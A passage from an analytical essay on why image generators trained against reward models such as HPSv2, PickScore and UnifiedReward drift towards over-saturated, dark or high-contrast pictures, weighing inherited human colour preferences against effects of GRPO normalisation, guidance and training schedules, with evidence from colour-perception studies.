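Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), a separate team at Tencent, write in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed regions. A general human taste for vividness would not easily explain these differences, because people are not generally thought to prefer purple pictures.

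The evidence for the list is thin. The paper's introduction presents it as a set of known biases but gives no measurement of hue for any of the three. The experiment it refers to used only PickScore. Annotators looked at the results of three training schedules for 200 prompts and marked the worst image if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, but had no option for purple. They marked the most images when training concentrated on the last quarter of the noise levels, where a generator settles texture and colour. The researchers attribute this to PickScore's preference for smooth images.

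The list may still be right, since people who regularly train generators notice what goes wrong. It would be easy to check. In CIELAB, a drift to red would raise the average a* of the generated pictures, a drift to purple would raise a* and lower b*, and overexposure would push many pixels close to an L* of 100.

### Where a leaning could come from

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of bias in a reward model: the generators and prompts behind its training images, the people who ranked them, and the design and training of the network. For colour, the network is the easiest to examine, because PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP models of the same size. If their colour leanings differ, the choice of backbone cannot fully explain the difference.

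CLIP's own leaning could still be part of the explanation. Shen and colleagues at Tencent mention that CLIPScore tends towards underexposure and HPSv2.1 towards oversaturation. Perhaps CLIP already leans dark, and HPSv2's labels were strong enough to reverse this while PickScore's were not. But the inpainting results count against that idea. On BrushNet, pairs chosen by CLIPScore slightly raised the average HPSv2 score, from 27.51 to 27.58, while PickScore's pairs lowered it, so the two models did not reward the same things in the same way.

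The June 2026 follow-up looks for the source of these leanings in the training labels. GPT-4 rated 1,000 preference pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPSv2's data, the preferred images scored 1.4 points higher than the rejected ones on brightness and 4.1 points higher on colour. In Pick-a-Pic, which trained PickScore, the gaps were 0.006 and −0.2. The researchers call this a natural explanation of the opposite leanings, but it explains only HPSv2's. Labels with almost no colour gap should produce a scorer that is roughly indifferent to colour, yet PickScore rewards muted pictures.

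A colour preference may also be hard to see in Pick-a-Pic's labels. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a nontrivial share of the dataset's comparisons are near ties, in which the typical favourite wins only about 54.5 per cent of the time. When choices are that close to chance, winners and losers will differ little on average in any quality, including ones people care about. As noted earlier, Pick-a-Pic's creators suspected that their users liked vivid images.

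The gap in HPSv2's data has its own problem, because the images come from generators of very different quality. Suppose a new generator beats an old one 80 per cent of the time because it draws hands properly, and its pictures also happen to be more saturated. A scorer that detects saturation more easily than bad hands could attribute some of those wins to colour. In the worst case it would attribute all of them to colour, which amounts to a score gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Given two equally good pictures with the same difference in saturation, it would then give the more saturated one an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. It would have learned this leaning from human choices, even if the raters had no colour preference at all.

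### Leanings that have nothing to do with colour

Scorers differ in other ways too, and some of these differences are easier to trace. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on part of HPSv3's preference data. In a long reinforcement learning run with this scorer, the generator began to add people the prompt hadn't mentioned and drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't ask for realism. Under the Arena-trained scorer, FLUX.2-dev had drifted the other way, from storybook illustration to photorealism.

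People may well like pictures with people in them, so the added figures could reflect an inherited taste. The anime is harder to explain, and could come from the preference data or from the generator inside the scorer. A run of the same length on HPSv3, which was trained on the same dataset with a different backbone, would help distinguish these two sources, but Liu and colleagues report only a 150-step comparison with HPSv3, using another training method.

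Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise the score of its images, using several scorers in turn. PickScore produced the largest increase in sexualised images, an average of 19 per cent for female subjects and 7 per cent for male ones. HPS and ImageReward mainly changed subjects' apparent race. After optimisation with either, a classifier labelled more than 80 per cent of the images of Black people as White.

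Those two scorers have different backbones and different annotators, but both draw prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of requests typed by Stable Diffusion users, though a language model cleaned up the ones used for HPSv2. A leaning that both scorers share could therefore come from what their training images usually showed, regardless of who ranked them. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scores for pictures of people at work tracked the real share of women in each occupation, which suggests that scorers partly reward whatever is typical.

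Scorers can evidently share some leanings and still differ in others. The preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found, for example, extends across different backbones.

### How one taste could produce opposite scorers

Someone who believes the models inherit human taste can answer that the reward models learned from different people doing different jobs. Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so a user who had asked for a dark forest knew how dark it should be. HPSv2's paid labellers judged pictures made from other people's prompts, and image quality took precedence over fit to the text. Mannering and colleagues note that the labellers' instructions also mentioned "personal aesthetic appeal". The same person could plausibly choose the vivid picture more often as an HPSv2 labeller than as a Pick-a-Pic user.

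The images themselves could matter even more. The imaginary public from the earlier calculation likes pictures best with 30 per cent extra saturation. It picks the more saturated picture 53 per cent of the time when choosing between 10 and 20 per cent extra, but only 47 per cent of the time when choosing between 40 and 50 per cent. A scorer that fits a straight line to the first set of choices will reward saturation, while one that fits a line to the second will penalise it, although both learned from the same public.

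GPT-4's ratings of the training data fit this account. Pick-a-Pic's images averaged 44.0 for colour and HPSv2's averaged 40.3. Even HPSv2's winning images, at 42.3, were below Pick-a-Pic's losing images, at 44.1. If human liking peaks somewhere near Pick-a-Pic's level, vivid images would win in HPSv2 and make little difference in Pick-a-Pic, which is what the follow-up found. This is only a possibility, because the scale is vague and the sample has only 1,000 pairs from each dataset, but it means that opposite leanings aren't enough to rule out a common human taste.

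A weakness of this reply is that it can explain almost anything. If HPSv2 favours red and PickScore favours purple, a defender can always say that HPSv2's raters liked red and PickScore's liked purple. The inheritance view is testable only with evidence of the raters' tastes that doesn't come from the reward models themselves.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The labels that already exist could settle part of this. One could fit the choices in each dataset with a Bradley–Terry model that gives every generator its own strength s and adds a term for colour:

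log-odds(image 1 beats image 2) = (s₁ − s₂) + b × (c₁ − c₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the overall quality of the generators that made the two images, c is each image's chroma, and b is the effect of colour after accounting for generator quality. If b is close to zero in HPSv2's data, vivid images won mostly because better generators made them. If b is clearly positive, raters probably favoured colour, though a generator's more vivid images could also be better in some other way. Adding a squared chroma term would show whether raters' preference peaks at some level of chroma.

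Separating the effect of the raters from the effect of the images would require new labels. Two groups, such as hobbyists and paid labellers, would each judge pictures from both datasets under the same instruction. If the groups label the same pictures differently, they have different tastes. If the labels vary only with the pictures, both scorers may reflect the same taste.

The last step is to hold the labels fixed and change the network. Liu and colleagues have already trained versions of their scorer on four generator backbones, and average accuracy on four preference tests ranged only from 69.9 to 71.6 per cent. Scorers with similar accuracy can still respond differently to a change in saturation. Giving all four the same recoloured pictures would show whether these do. If they all respond alike, the leaning probably comes from the data they share. If one gives higher scores to red and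 another to purple, the raters can't be the reason for the difference.

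## The view that the optimiser makes images extreme

A reward model's preference for vivid colour can be very small. Wang and colleagues found that HPSv2 and UnifiedReward often give nearly identical scores to pictures made for the same prompt, so a slightly more vivid picture may score only a little higher. On the optimiser view, this difference matters only because training enlarges it.

### How GRPO treats small gaps

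GRPO turns the score r of each image in a group into an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean score and σ is its standard deviation. The further an image's advantage is from zero, the more it changes the generator in training. Subtracting the mean keeps images from being rewarded just because their prompt is easy and everything scores well on it. Dividing by σ keeps the updates a similar size whatever units the scorer uses.

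If four images score 0.2890, 0.2892, 0.2894 and 0.2896, the mean is 0.2893 and the standard deviation is 0.000224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they instead score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, the gaps are a hundred times as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same.

CLIP-based scorers typically multiply raw scores by about 100 before converting them to win probabilities. On that scale, the best image in the first group has a 51.5 per cent chance of beating the worst, and the best in the second has a 99.8 per cent chance, yet GRPO treats the two groups as equally strong evidence.

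Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and show that the size of the update is proportional to 1/σ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with CLIP scores and proves that dividing by σ makes the advantage a biased estimate of the true one.

The division could also explain why colour goes wrong late in a run. In an invented example, scores within a group vary for two independent reasons, quality and saturation. Early on, quality contributes a spread of 0.01 and saturation a spread of 0.0005. The correlation between advantage and saturation is then 0.0005 / √(0.01² + 0.0005²), or 0.05, so training barely pushes on saturation. Later, the generator has learned most of what it can about quality from the scorer, and the spread from quality has also fallen to 0.0005.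 The correlation is now 0.71, so training pushes on saturation 14 times as hard, although the scorer's bias towards saturation hasn't changed. Without the division, the push would have stayed the same.

This fits the HPSv2 run, in which the colours collapsed only at around step 160. It also fits the 2026 survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, which describes over-saturated colour as a symptom of late training.

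Wang and colleagues' formula divides by the standard deviation of the group. However, they trained their score-based versions with a method called Flow-GRPO, and *CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A batch covers many prompts, whose scores can differ a good deal, so a group with tiny gaps between its scores would usually get small advantages. If their runs used the standard implementation, the illusory advantage can't work quite as they describe.

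Sun and colleagues tested a different formula with the same scorers. They divided by the batch's deviation and raised the size of each gap to a power above 1. If the power is 2, a gap one-tenth as large counts for one-hundredth as much. On FLUX.1-dev, their version scored 0.67 and an ordinary GRPO method scored 0.54 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and places. They also saw less exaggerated contrast, but they judged that by eye. Because they changed two things at once, the result doesn't show how much the divisor mattered.

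### Win rates instead of scores

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats. A vision-language model picks the winner of each pair. With this reward, FLUX.1-dev kept its original look during prolonged training.

That result alone could mean that the pairwise judge is a better scorer. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept UnifiedReward and changed only how they used its scores. They scored the eight images as before, compared the scores pair by pair, and trained on the resulting win rates. The drift to darkness was much weaker. This is good evidence for the optimiser view, because the scorer was the same in both runs.

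| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Prompt-following test (UniGenBench) | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

In the second row, training on HPSv2 made pictures over-saturated and less faithful to their prompts, yet two scorers not used in the training rated them slightly higher than the originals. Checking one scorer with another may therefore miss a colour problem.

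The control shows that win rates help, but it doesn't support Wang and colleagues' explanation. Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. Four images with no ties have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as in the example above. Win rates can even enlarge small gaps, since two images with almost equal scores are still a full rank apart.

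Win rates do remove the extra reward for being extreme. In a group of eight, one picture might be much darker than the rest and score far above them, while the other seven have only slightly different scores. With scores, the dark picture's advantage is about 2.6. With win rates it is 1.5, the same as if it had won by a tiny margin. A generator trained on win rates therefore gains nothing from making the best picture in that group even darker. Removing the extra reward seems a more likely reason for the improvement, though nobody has tested it separately.

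### Why training the last steps favours colour

Methods that follow the scorer's gradient directly have a different weakness. ReFL and a similar method, DRaFT, train only the later denoising steps. According to Shen and colleagues at Tencent, this is because sending a gradient back through many steps takes a lot of computation and can make the gradient explode, and DRaFT becomes unstable beyond about five steps. They add that ReFL avoids the long chain by predicting the final image in one jump, but this prediction is inaccurate while the picture is still mostly noise.

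The layout is largely settled by the late steps. If a scorer gives higher scores to pictures with better composition and richer colour, training at those steps can enrich the colour but can do little about the composition. Training therefore raises the score mostly by changing texture and colour.

The Tencent team's alternative starts from a finished picture x₀ and adds known noise ε to get x = αx₀ + σε, where α and σ set the mix. Because the team knows the noise, it can recover the picture as (x − σε)/α. The generator has to predict only a small part of the noise, so the scorer gets a clean picture even at an early step. The team also gives late steps less weight. When the team removed either the early-step training or the reduced weighting, over-saturation returned. That result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the annotators' judgements of late training, which didn't separate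 colour from smoothness or lack of detail.

In an older comparison, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) used several methods to train Stable Diffusion 2 on the same scorer, ImageReward, with 1.5 million prompts. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.82 with DRaFT and to 0.85 with their own reinforcement learning method. They found that DRaFT, like ReFL, often produced over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise, and that their own method was less prone to this. This fault concerns detail rather than colour, but it shows that two methods can reach similar scores with different side effects.

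### Contrast that earns little or no reward

*NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the optimiser view because it examines whether the scorer rewards the change at all. The paper studies flow models, image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 that start from noise and move towards a picture in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which sets the direction and size of the move.

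With PickScore as the reward, three training methods all made Stable Diffusion 3.5's velocities 5 to 15 per cent larger. One of them was DPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so GRPO's formula can't be the only cause of trouble. If every velocity grows by a fraction δ, the finished picture x₀ becomes

x₀′ = (1 + δ)x₀ − δε

where ε is the starting noise. The picture and the noise are almost uncorrelated, so the average squared size of the result grows by about 2δ, or 20 per cent when δ is 0.1. In the decoded pictures, the variance of luminance rose by 24 to 46 per cent. That corresponds to an 11 to 21 per cent rise in its standard deviation, and hence in contrast. The variance of the colour signals also moved away from the original generator's.

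Pan and colleagues then calculated how slightly larger velocities would change the score of each of 6,400 pictures. The score would rise for some pictures and fall for others, and the average change was close to zero. The spread across pictures was 3 to 100 times the size of the average, depending on the denoising step. They conclude that larger velocities do not consistently raise the score.

That claim is slightly too strong. With 6,400 pictures, an average one-third of the standard deviation is about 27 standard errors from zero, so at some steps the scorer responds consistently, if weakly. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers added a penalty that applies only when a velocity exceeds the original model's, and this reduced the excess contrast while keeping most of the gain in score. Most of the extra contrast was evidently not needed to raise the score.

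### Steering past the scorer's own favourite

A reward model can also steer an image as it forms, without training the image generator. This is called reward guidance. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows mathematically that the usual method overshoots.

The aim is to scale each picture's probability in proportion to e^(λr), where r is the score and λ sets the strength. Doing this exactly would require averaging e^(λr) over every finished picture that the current noisy one could become. That takes too much computation, so most methods use one guess at the finished picture, or a few. Using a single guess ignores the remaining uncertainty, so the method pushes the picture too strongly towards a high score.

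To apply their result to lightness, suppose the lightness of pictures for a prompt follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the score is highest at a lightness of 70 and falls with the square of the distance from 70. The table uses their formulas for exact guidance and for guidance with one guess.

| Strength (λ × variance) | Exact: mean lightness | Exact: standard deviation | One guess: mean lightness | One guess: standard deviation |
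|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 64.5 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 5.8 | 71.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 4.5 | 75.6 | 1.4 |

At the higher strengths, one-guess guidance makes pictures that are lighter than the scorer itself likes best, and nearly all equally light. Taking more guesses helps only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose damping, which weakens the guidance early on, when the finished picture is still uncertain, and restores it towards the end:

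λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λs_t²)

Here s_t² is the remaining variance of the finished picture at time t. For a simple bell curve, this gives the exact answer with no extra computation.

Tests on FLUX.1-dev compared ordinary guidance with damped guidance. In one test, the generator's prompt described a dull, desaturated Indian market under a gloomy sky, while ImageReward scored the picture against a prompt for a vibrant market with colourful stalls. Ordinary guidance brightened the lamps and left everything else washed out. Damping improved brightness and colour across the whole scene. In another test, the reward was the amount of blue minus the amounts of red and green. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damping turned its sweater and the background blue and left the fox orange.

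These pictures are selected examples without colour measurements, and the scorer in the market test was explicitly asked for vivid colour. They still show that the same reward can produce either a crude exploit or a reasonable edit, depending on how the guidance applies it.

The mathematical result depends on a score that peaks and then falls. If the score rises in a straight line and the pictures follow a bell curve, one guess gives the same pull as exact guidance, because the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the pull's direction or size. Lightness then keeps increasing with λ even under exact guidance. If a scorer has learned to reward saturation without limit, better guidance can't correct that.

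### A reward for brightness alone

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used image brightness itself as the reward, so the scorer's preference was known. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures of black animals, so the reward conflicted with the prompt. They then applied DNO, an existing method that repeatedly adjusts the noise the generator uses, following the reward's gradient. After 50 rounds, it had produced an overly white, unrealistic picture.

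MIRA adjusts the noise in the same way but adds a penalty for moving the distribution of pictures away from what the generator would normally make. Under the same brightness reward, its pictures stayed closer to the prompt and looked more realistic. With a reward for darkness instead, DNO's pictures went almost black and lost details such as a white cat.

The team also reports average brightness rewards on prompts for 45 ordinary animals.

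| Method | Average brightness reward |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | −0.123 |
| Best of 50 images | 0.105 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.570 |
| MIRA | 0.805 |
| DNO | 0.945 |

All four methods used the same reward and moved the images in the rewarded direction, but by very different amounts. Best-of-50 moved them least, as expected of a method that only selects from generated images. MIRA got most of the way to DNO's score, so a large increase in brightness doesn't have to ruin the picture.

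### Over-saturation without a reward model

Generators can over-saturate pictures even when no reward model is involved. The usual cause is classifier-free guidance, the setting behind the guidance scales of 3 and 9 in Pick-a-Pic. At each step, the network predicts the finished picture twice, once with the prompt (D_p) and once without it (D₀). The generator then exaggerates the difference:

D = D_p + (w − 1)(D_p − D₀)

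Here w is the guidance scale, and at w = 1 there is no exaggeration.

*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) splits the difference D_p − D₀ into two parts, one parallel to the predicted picture (a multiple of the picture itself) and one at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part multiplies every value in the picture by the same factor. If mid-grey is 0, adding half of the picture to itself turns a red value of 0.4 into 0.6 and a blue value of −0.2 into −0.3. The pixel moves away from grey, and across the picture, light areas get lighter and dark areas get darker. When the researchers applied only the parallel part, saturation rose and quality barely changed. Most of the improvement in quality came from the part at right angles.

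This still applies to recent generators. *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) applies the same split to the velocities of flow models. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) uses a related form of guidance that exaggerates the difference between a strong model and a weak one, and its pictures become over-saturated above a scale of about 2. The parallel part makes up 50 to 60 per cent of the update's length. When it is removed, over-saturation returns at scales of 2.5 to 3, so the parallel part can't be the whole cause. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, blame a build-up of redundant information in the broad, smooth parts of the picture. They reduced over-saturation in several versions of Stable Diffusion, up to version 3.5, by weakening the guidance in those parts.

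Guidance alone can't explain the Pref-GRPO results, because Wang and colleagues compared all their trained generators at the same guidance scale of 3.5. But guidance may have influenced the scorers. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPSv2 and ImageReward strongly favour pictures made with high guidance, and suggests that the scorers learned this from people's preference for rich colour. If so, a side effect of guidance can enter the preference data, and training can then reproduce it even at a modest guidance scale.

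Training on a reward can also enlarge the velocities, much as guidance does, but the effect is harder to correct. Shrinking the velocities back to their normal size removes the artefacts of guidance. When Pan and colleagues tried this on generators trained on a reward, the score hardly changed in most cases, and the pictures still had over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting. The rest of the network had apparently adapted to the larger velocities.

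### Why early diffusion models avoided dark and bright pictures

Early versions of Stable Diffusion had the opposite problem. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the models produced only pictures of medium brightness, even when the prompt called for a very dark or very bright one.

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from pictures, and the noisiest training examples should be pure noise. In Stable Diffusion, they still contained a faint trace of the picture. *One More Step* (2023) gives the picture's remaining strength at the last step as 0.068, against almost 1 for the noise. Noise averages out over a large area, but overall brightness doesn't. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed picture of 64 × 64 values per channel, so the average of the noise typically differs from zero by only 1/64, or about 0.016. A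 picture whose average is one unit away from zero shifts the average of the noisy example by 0.068, more than four times as much. The model could therefore detect overall brightness in its noisiest examples, and it learned to rely on it.

Image generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero. Because that average matches a medium-bright picture, the model produces one. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports the same flaw in SDXL, which its developers retrained on a schedule that ends in pure noise. They also had to change what the network predicts, because a network trained to predict the noise in an all-noise example can simply return its input and learn nothing about making pictures.

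This may also help explain the brightness experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Best-of-50 draws fresh noise each time, and the average of that noise is always near zero, so very bright pictures are rare. A method that adjusts the noise can shift the average and so steer the model towards a bright picture.

The flaw doesn't apply to FLUX.1-dev or to other flow models that use the same mixing formula, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, because only noise remains at t = 1. It therefore can't explain their drift to garish or dark pictures, and in older models it would have worked against such a drift. It probably still has an indirect effect, because the training data for scorers built on the older generators' pictures will have included few very dark or very bright examples, so those scorers are likely to rate such pictures unreliably.

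### An optimiser needs a direction

An obvious objection is that an optimiser can only amplify a preference the scorer already has. Dividing an advantage by a standard deviation changes its size but not its sign. Wang and colleagues kept the generator, prompts and training method the same, yet HPSv2 led to saturated pictures and UnifiedReward to dark ones, so the difference must have come from the scorers. Zhai and colleagues' pictures likewise turned white or black depending on the reward.

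A steady drift towards one kind of colour needs a consistent bias, though the bias can be small. Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the problem as amplified noise, but random errors point in different directions on different prompts and should largely cancel over a long run. Their own test supports this, because when they reversed each pairwise result with a probability of 10 per cent, Pref-GRPO's score for following prompts fell only from 69.46 to 67.92.

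Scorers may also differ in how easily a generator can exploit them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that scorers which predict people's choices less accurately are more prone to reward hacking, because a generator can raise their scores through superficial features. It also criticises the use of one target score for every prompt, since some prompts can't reach it with a faithful image. A picture of a dim cellar, for example, might reach the target only if the cellar were made brighter. But the loss in that paper is a constant target minus the score, so changing the target doesn't alter the gradient. The problem is that the loss keeps falling as the score rises, so the optimiser keeps pushing the generator towards higher scores even after it reaches the target.

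The objection is convincing for the choice between vivid and dark pictures. It is weaker for contrast, because Pan and colleagues found that training added excess contrast that the scorer barely rewarded. A control run with random scores, which have no preferred direction, and all other settings unchanged could show how much of the effect comes from the optimiser alone. Any consistent rise in contrast or chroma in that run would come from the training method, and any further rise under a real scorer would come from the scorer's preferences and the way training amplifies them.

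## How much brightness, saturation and contrast people prefer

Long before image generators existed, researchers evaluating screens and other imaging systems measured how much colour people like in pictures. Their experiments test the inheritance view's assumption that people like vivid colour, and show roughly where adding more stops making pictures more appealing.

### The Eindhoven experiments

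The classic experiments come from Eindhoven in the Netherlands. De Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995), in *Naturalness and image quality*, converted pictures of natural scenes to CIELUV, a colour space closely related to CIELAB, and multiplied the chroma of every pixel by a constant while keeping its lightness and hue the same. A multiplier of 0.5 moves each colour halfway to grey, and 1.5 moves it half as far again from grey. Keeping lightness fixed avoids the darkening seen in the terracotta pixel when its HSV saturation went up. They also made versions with different hues but the same chroma. Ten people rated the quality and naturalness of the pictures.

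Ratings of preference and naturalness mostly rose and fell together. Both dropped as soon as the hues moved away from the original, and changes in chroma lowered them less than changes in hue. When chroma changed, the two ratings differed slightly but consistently, because people preferred pictures a little more colourful than the ones they found most natural.

*Naturalness and Image Quality* (de Ridder, 1996) varied the saturation of pictures at several levels of lightness and also asked people how colourful each one looked. Perceived colourfulness rose steadily with average saturation, while quality and naturalness rose and then fell at every lightness level. People could evidently still see the extra colour after they had stopped liking it. The gap between quality and naturalness was largest at the original lightness and smallest in the darkest pictures. A scorer that rewards extra colour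 equally in night scenes and sunny ones would therefore depart from human taste.

In a 2009 replication, *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues showed 20 people two scenes at six chroma multipliers: 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. Each version appeared once as a flat picture and four times with different amounts of 3D depth. In separate sessions, people rated quality, naturalness and depth on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". They rated quality highest at 1.2 and naturalness highest at 1.0, the original chroma. Both ratings were lower at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8.

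The inverted U was clear, but the gap between the two peaks was small. For flat pictures, the difference between the quality and naturalness ratings didn't vary significantly with chroma (p = 0.89). For 3D pictures it did (p = 0.001), but the effect was very small. That test also treated 960 ratings from 20 people as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. The figure of 1.2 is also approximate, because the nearest multipliers tested were 1.0 and 1.4 and the real peak could be anywhere between them.

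### Does liking really fall after the peak?

Some of the drop at 1.8 may have come from the display's limited colour range. Multiplying chroma by 1.8 produces many colours that an ordinary display can't show, and Kuijsters and colleagues replaced any red, green or blue value outside the display's range with the nearest value inside it. This can erase the folds in a red jacket and shift its hue. People who rated such a picture lower may have disliked these flaws more than the strong colour.

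Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Subjective evaluation of natural high‐saturated images on a wide gamut display*, used a screen that can show more saturated colours than a standard screen. They first measured the level of chroma that viewers liked best, then showed them versions of the pictures with less and more chroma. Ratings of how pleasant and exciting the pictures felt did not drop when chroma rose above the preferred level.

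This is the best evidence against a steep decline, but it only partly contradicts the Eindhoven results. The viewers still had a preferred level, and a picture can feel pleasant and exciting without looking like a good photograph. On a good enough screen, how much people like a picture may level off over some range before it falls, which is still very different from a score that keeps rising.

### Why people accept slightly unnatural colour

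Kuijsters and colleagues explain the gap with a theory that people judge a picture by its naturalness and its usefulness, meaning how easily they can tell the things in it apart. Extra chroma moves the colours further apart, which makes a ripe berry easier to pick out from the leaves. Up to a point, that gain outweighs the loss of naturalness.

The theory also explains the results for hue. Shifting all the hues makes a picture less natural without making it more useful, because it doesn't spread the colours out. The same applies to colour temperature, which runs from yellowish to bluish white. Kuijsters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that varied the white of a picture from 4,650 to 10,300 kelvin. Quality and naturalness fell by similar amounts on either side of the original 6,500.

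Their results support the theory only in part. Pictures with more chroma seemed to have slightly more depth, even when they were flat, as one would expect if colour helped people separate objects. The theory also predicts that real 3D depth should make pictures both more useful and more natural, but it raised only the naturalness ratings.

Yendrikhovski, Blommaert and de Ridder (1998), in *Perceptually optimal color reproduction*, turned a similar idea into a model with separate indices for naturalness, colourfulness and quality. Quality in this model is a weighted sum of the other two, according to Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023), in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*. A simplified version shows how such a sum produces a peak. Let k be the chroma multiplier, and suppose that colourfulness rises in a straight line while naturalness falls with the square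 of the distance from the original:

Q(k) = b × k − a × (k − 1)²

Here b is the value people place on colourfulness and a is how quickly the picture starts to look wrong. Quality is highest at

k = 1 + b / (2a)

If b is 0.4 times a, the peak is at 1.2, as in the replication. If naturalness falls twice as fast, the peak moves to 1.1, and if it falls half as fast, the peak moves to 1.4. So the best level can differ between pictures even when the taste for colour is the same.

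Colourfulness is easy to calculate from pixel values, but naturalness depends on what the picture shows. If a scorer learned the formula's colourfulness term well and its naturalness term poorly, its scores would peak when pictures were much too colourful, or never peak.

### Why a shirt tolerates more change than a face

People remember familiar things, such as skin, grass and sky, as having typical colours, which researchers call memory colours. *Color reproduction and the naturalness constraint* (1999) treats the naturalness of an object's colour as its similarity to the memory colour. The further the colour is from the memory colour, the less likely people are to call it natural, and this likelihood falls roughly along a bell curve.

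In that paper's experiments, people agreed more about whether skin, grass and sky looked natural than about whether a shirt did, probably because a shirt can be almost any colour. A viewer who would notice that a face is too orange can't tell from a photograph that a turquoise shirt was really pale blue. People also tolerated changes to the whole picture slightly more than changes to a single object.

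The paper proposes a naturalness constraint, under which the most critical object determines how natural the whole picture looks. In a photograph of a fruit stall, one could raise the saturation of the mangoes and awnings a long way before anyone objected, but a much smaller increase would make the stallholder's face look sunburnt. By this rule, the face sets the limit for the whole picture, even if it fills only a small part of the frame.

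In *Color Enhancement of Digital Images by Experts and Preference Judgments by Observers* (2006), imaging experts retouched photographs to their own taste, and untrained observers chose between the versions. The observers looked mainly at sky, skin and grass when a picture contained them. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko varied the colours of several scenes and found that the version with the highest quality was close to the original for some scenes and clearly different for others.

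*Image naturalness model based on prototypical memory colors (sky, grass, and skin)* (2022) notes, however, that the memory colours researchers obtain depend on the experimental method and on whether people judge plain patches or images. A scorer therefore can't judge naturalness correctly by comparing every sky with one standard blue.

### What happens when photographs lose colour

Lin and colleagues tested much larger sets of pictures than the Eindhoven group, but the only change they made was to remove the colour. They took 400 photographs from a standard collection used in research on emotion. Half were pleasant, such as landscapes and couples, and half were unpleasant, such as fights and dangerous animals. Each participant saw the colour and greyscale versions of every photograph about a day apart, for one second each, and rated them from −100 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant).

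Each of the three experiments had 33 participants. The first two compared colour with greyscale, once online and once in a laboratory. The third compared the original with a version at half the saturation. The table shows how much higher the full-colour version scored, with the effect size (Cohen's d_z) in brackets.

| Comparison | Pleasant photographs | Unpleasant photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour against greyscale, online | +10.0 (1.10) | −1.7 (−0.63) |
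| Colour against greyscale, laboratory | +7.2 (1.22) | −1.3 (−0.51) |
| Full against half saturation, online | +1.9 (0.79) | +0.5 (0.42) |

The effect sizes look large next to the differences in points because d_z divides the average difference by how much that difference varies between participants. A small effect that nearly everyone shares gets a high d_z. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 0.79 means about 79 per cent of participants gave the fully saturated pleasant photographs higher average ratings, even though the average gain was less than two points on a 200-point scale.

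People can easily miss a small preference of this kind in themselves. In the third experiment, only four participants reported any systematic difference in how the pictures were presented, and none mentioned saturation. Raters who pass on a taste for colour may not know it, and asking them to explain their choices might not reveal it.

Each extra bit of colour also seems to matter less than the last. Going from grey to full colour added 7 to 10 points to the pleasant photographs, but going from half to full saturation added only 1.9. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment, but the second half of the saturation seems to provide only a fifth to a quarter of the total benefit, which is consistent with a curve that flattens as it approaches a peak.

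Lin and colleagues suggest that once a picture has colour, more saturation always makes it more pleasant, as long as it still looks natural. They never raised saturation above the original level, so their experiments can't establish where that limit is. Alternatively, they suggest that pleasant and unpleasant pictures have different ideal levels of saturation.

### Paintings with more saturated colours

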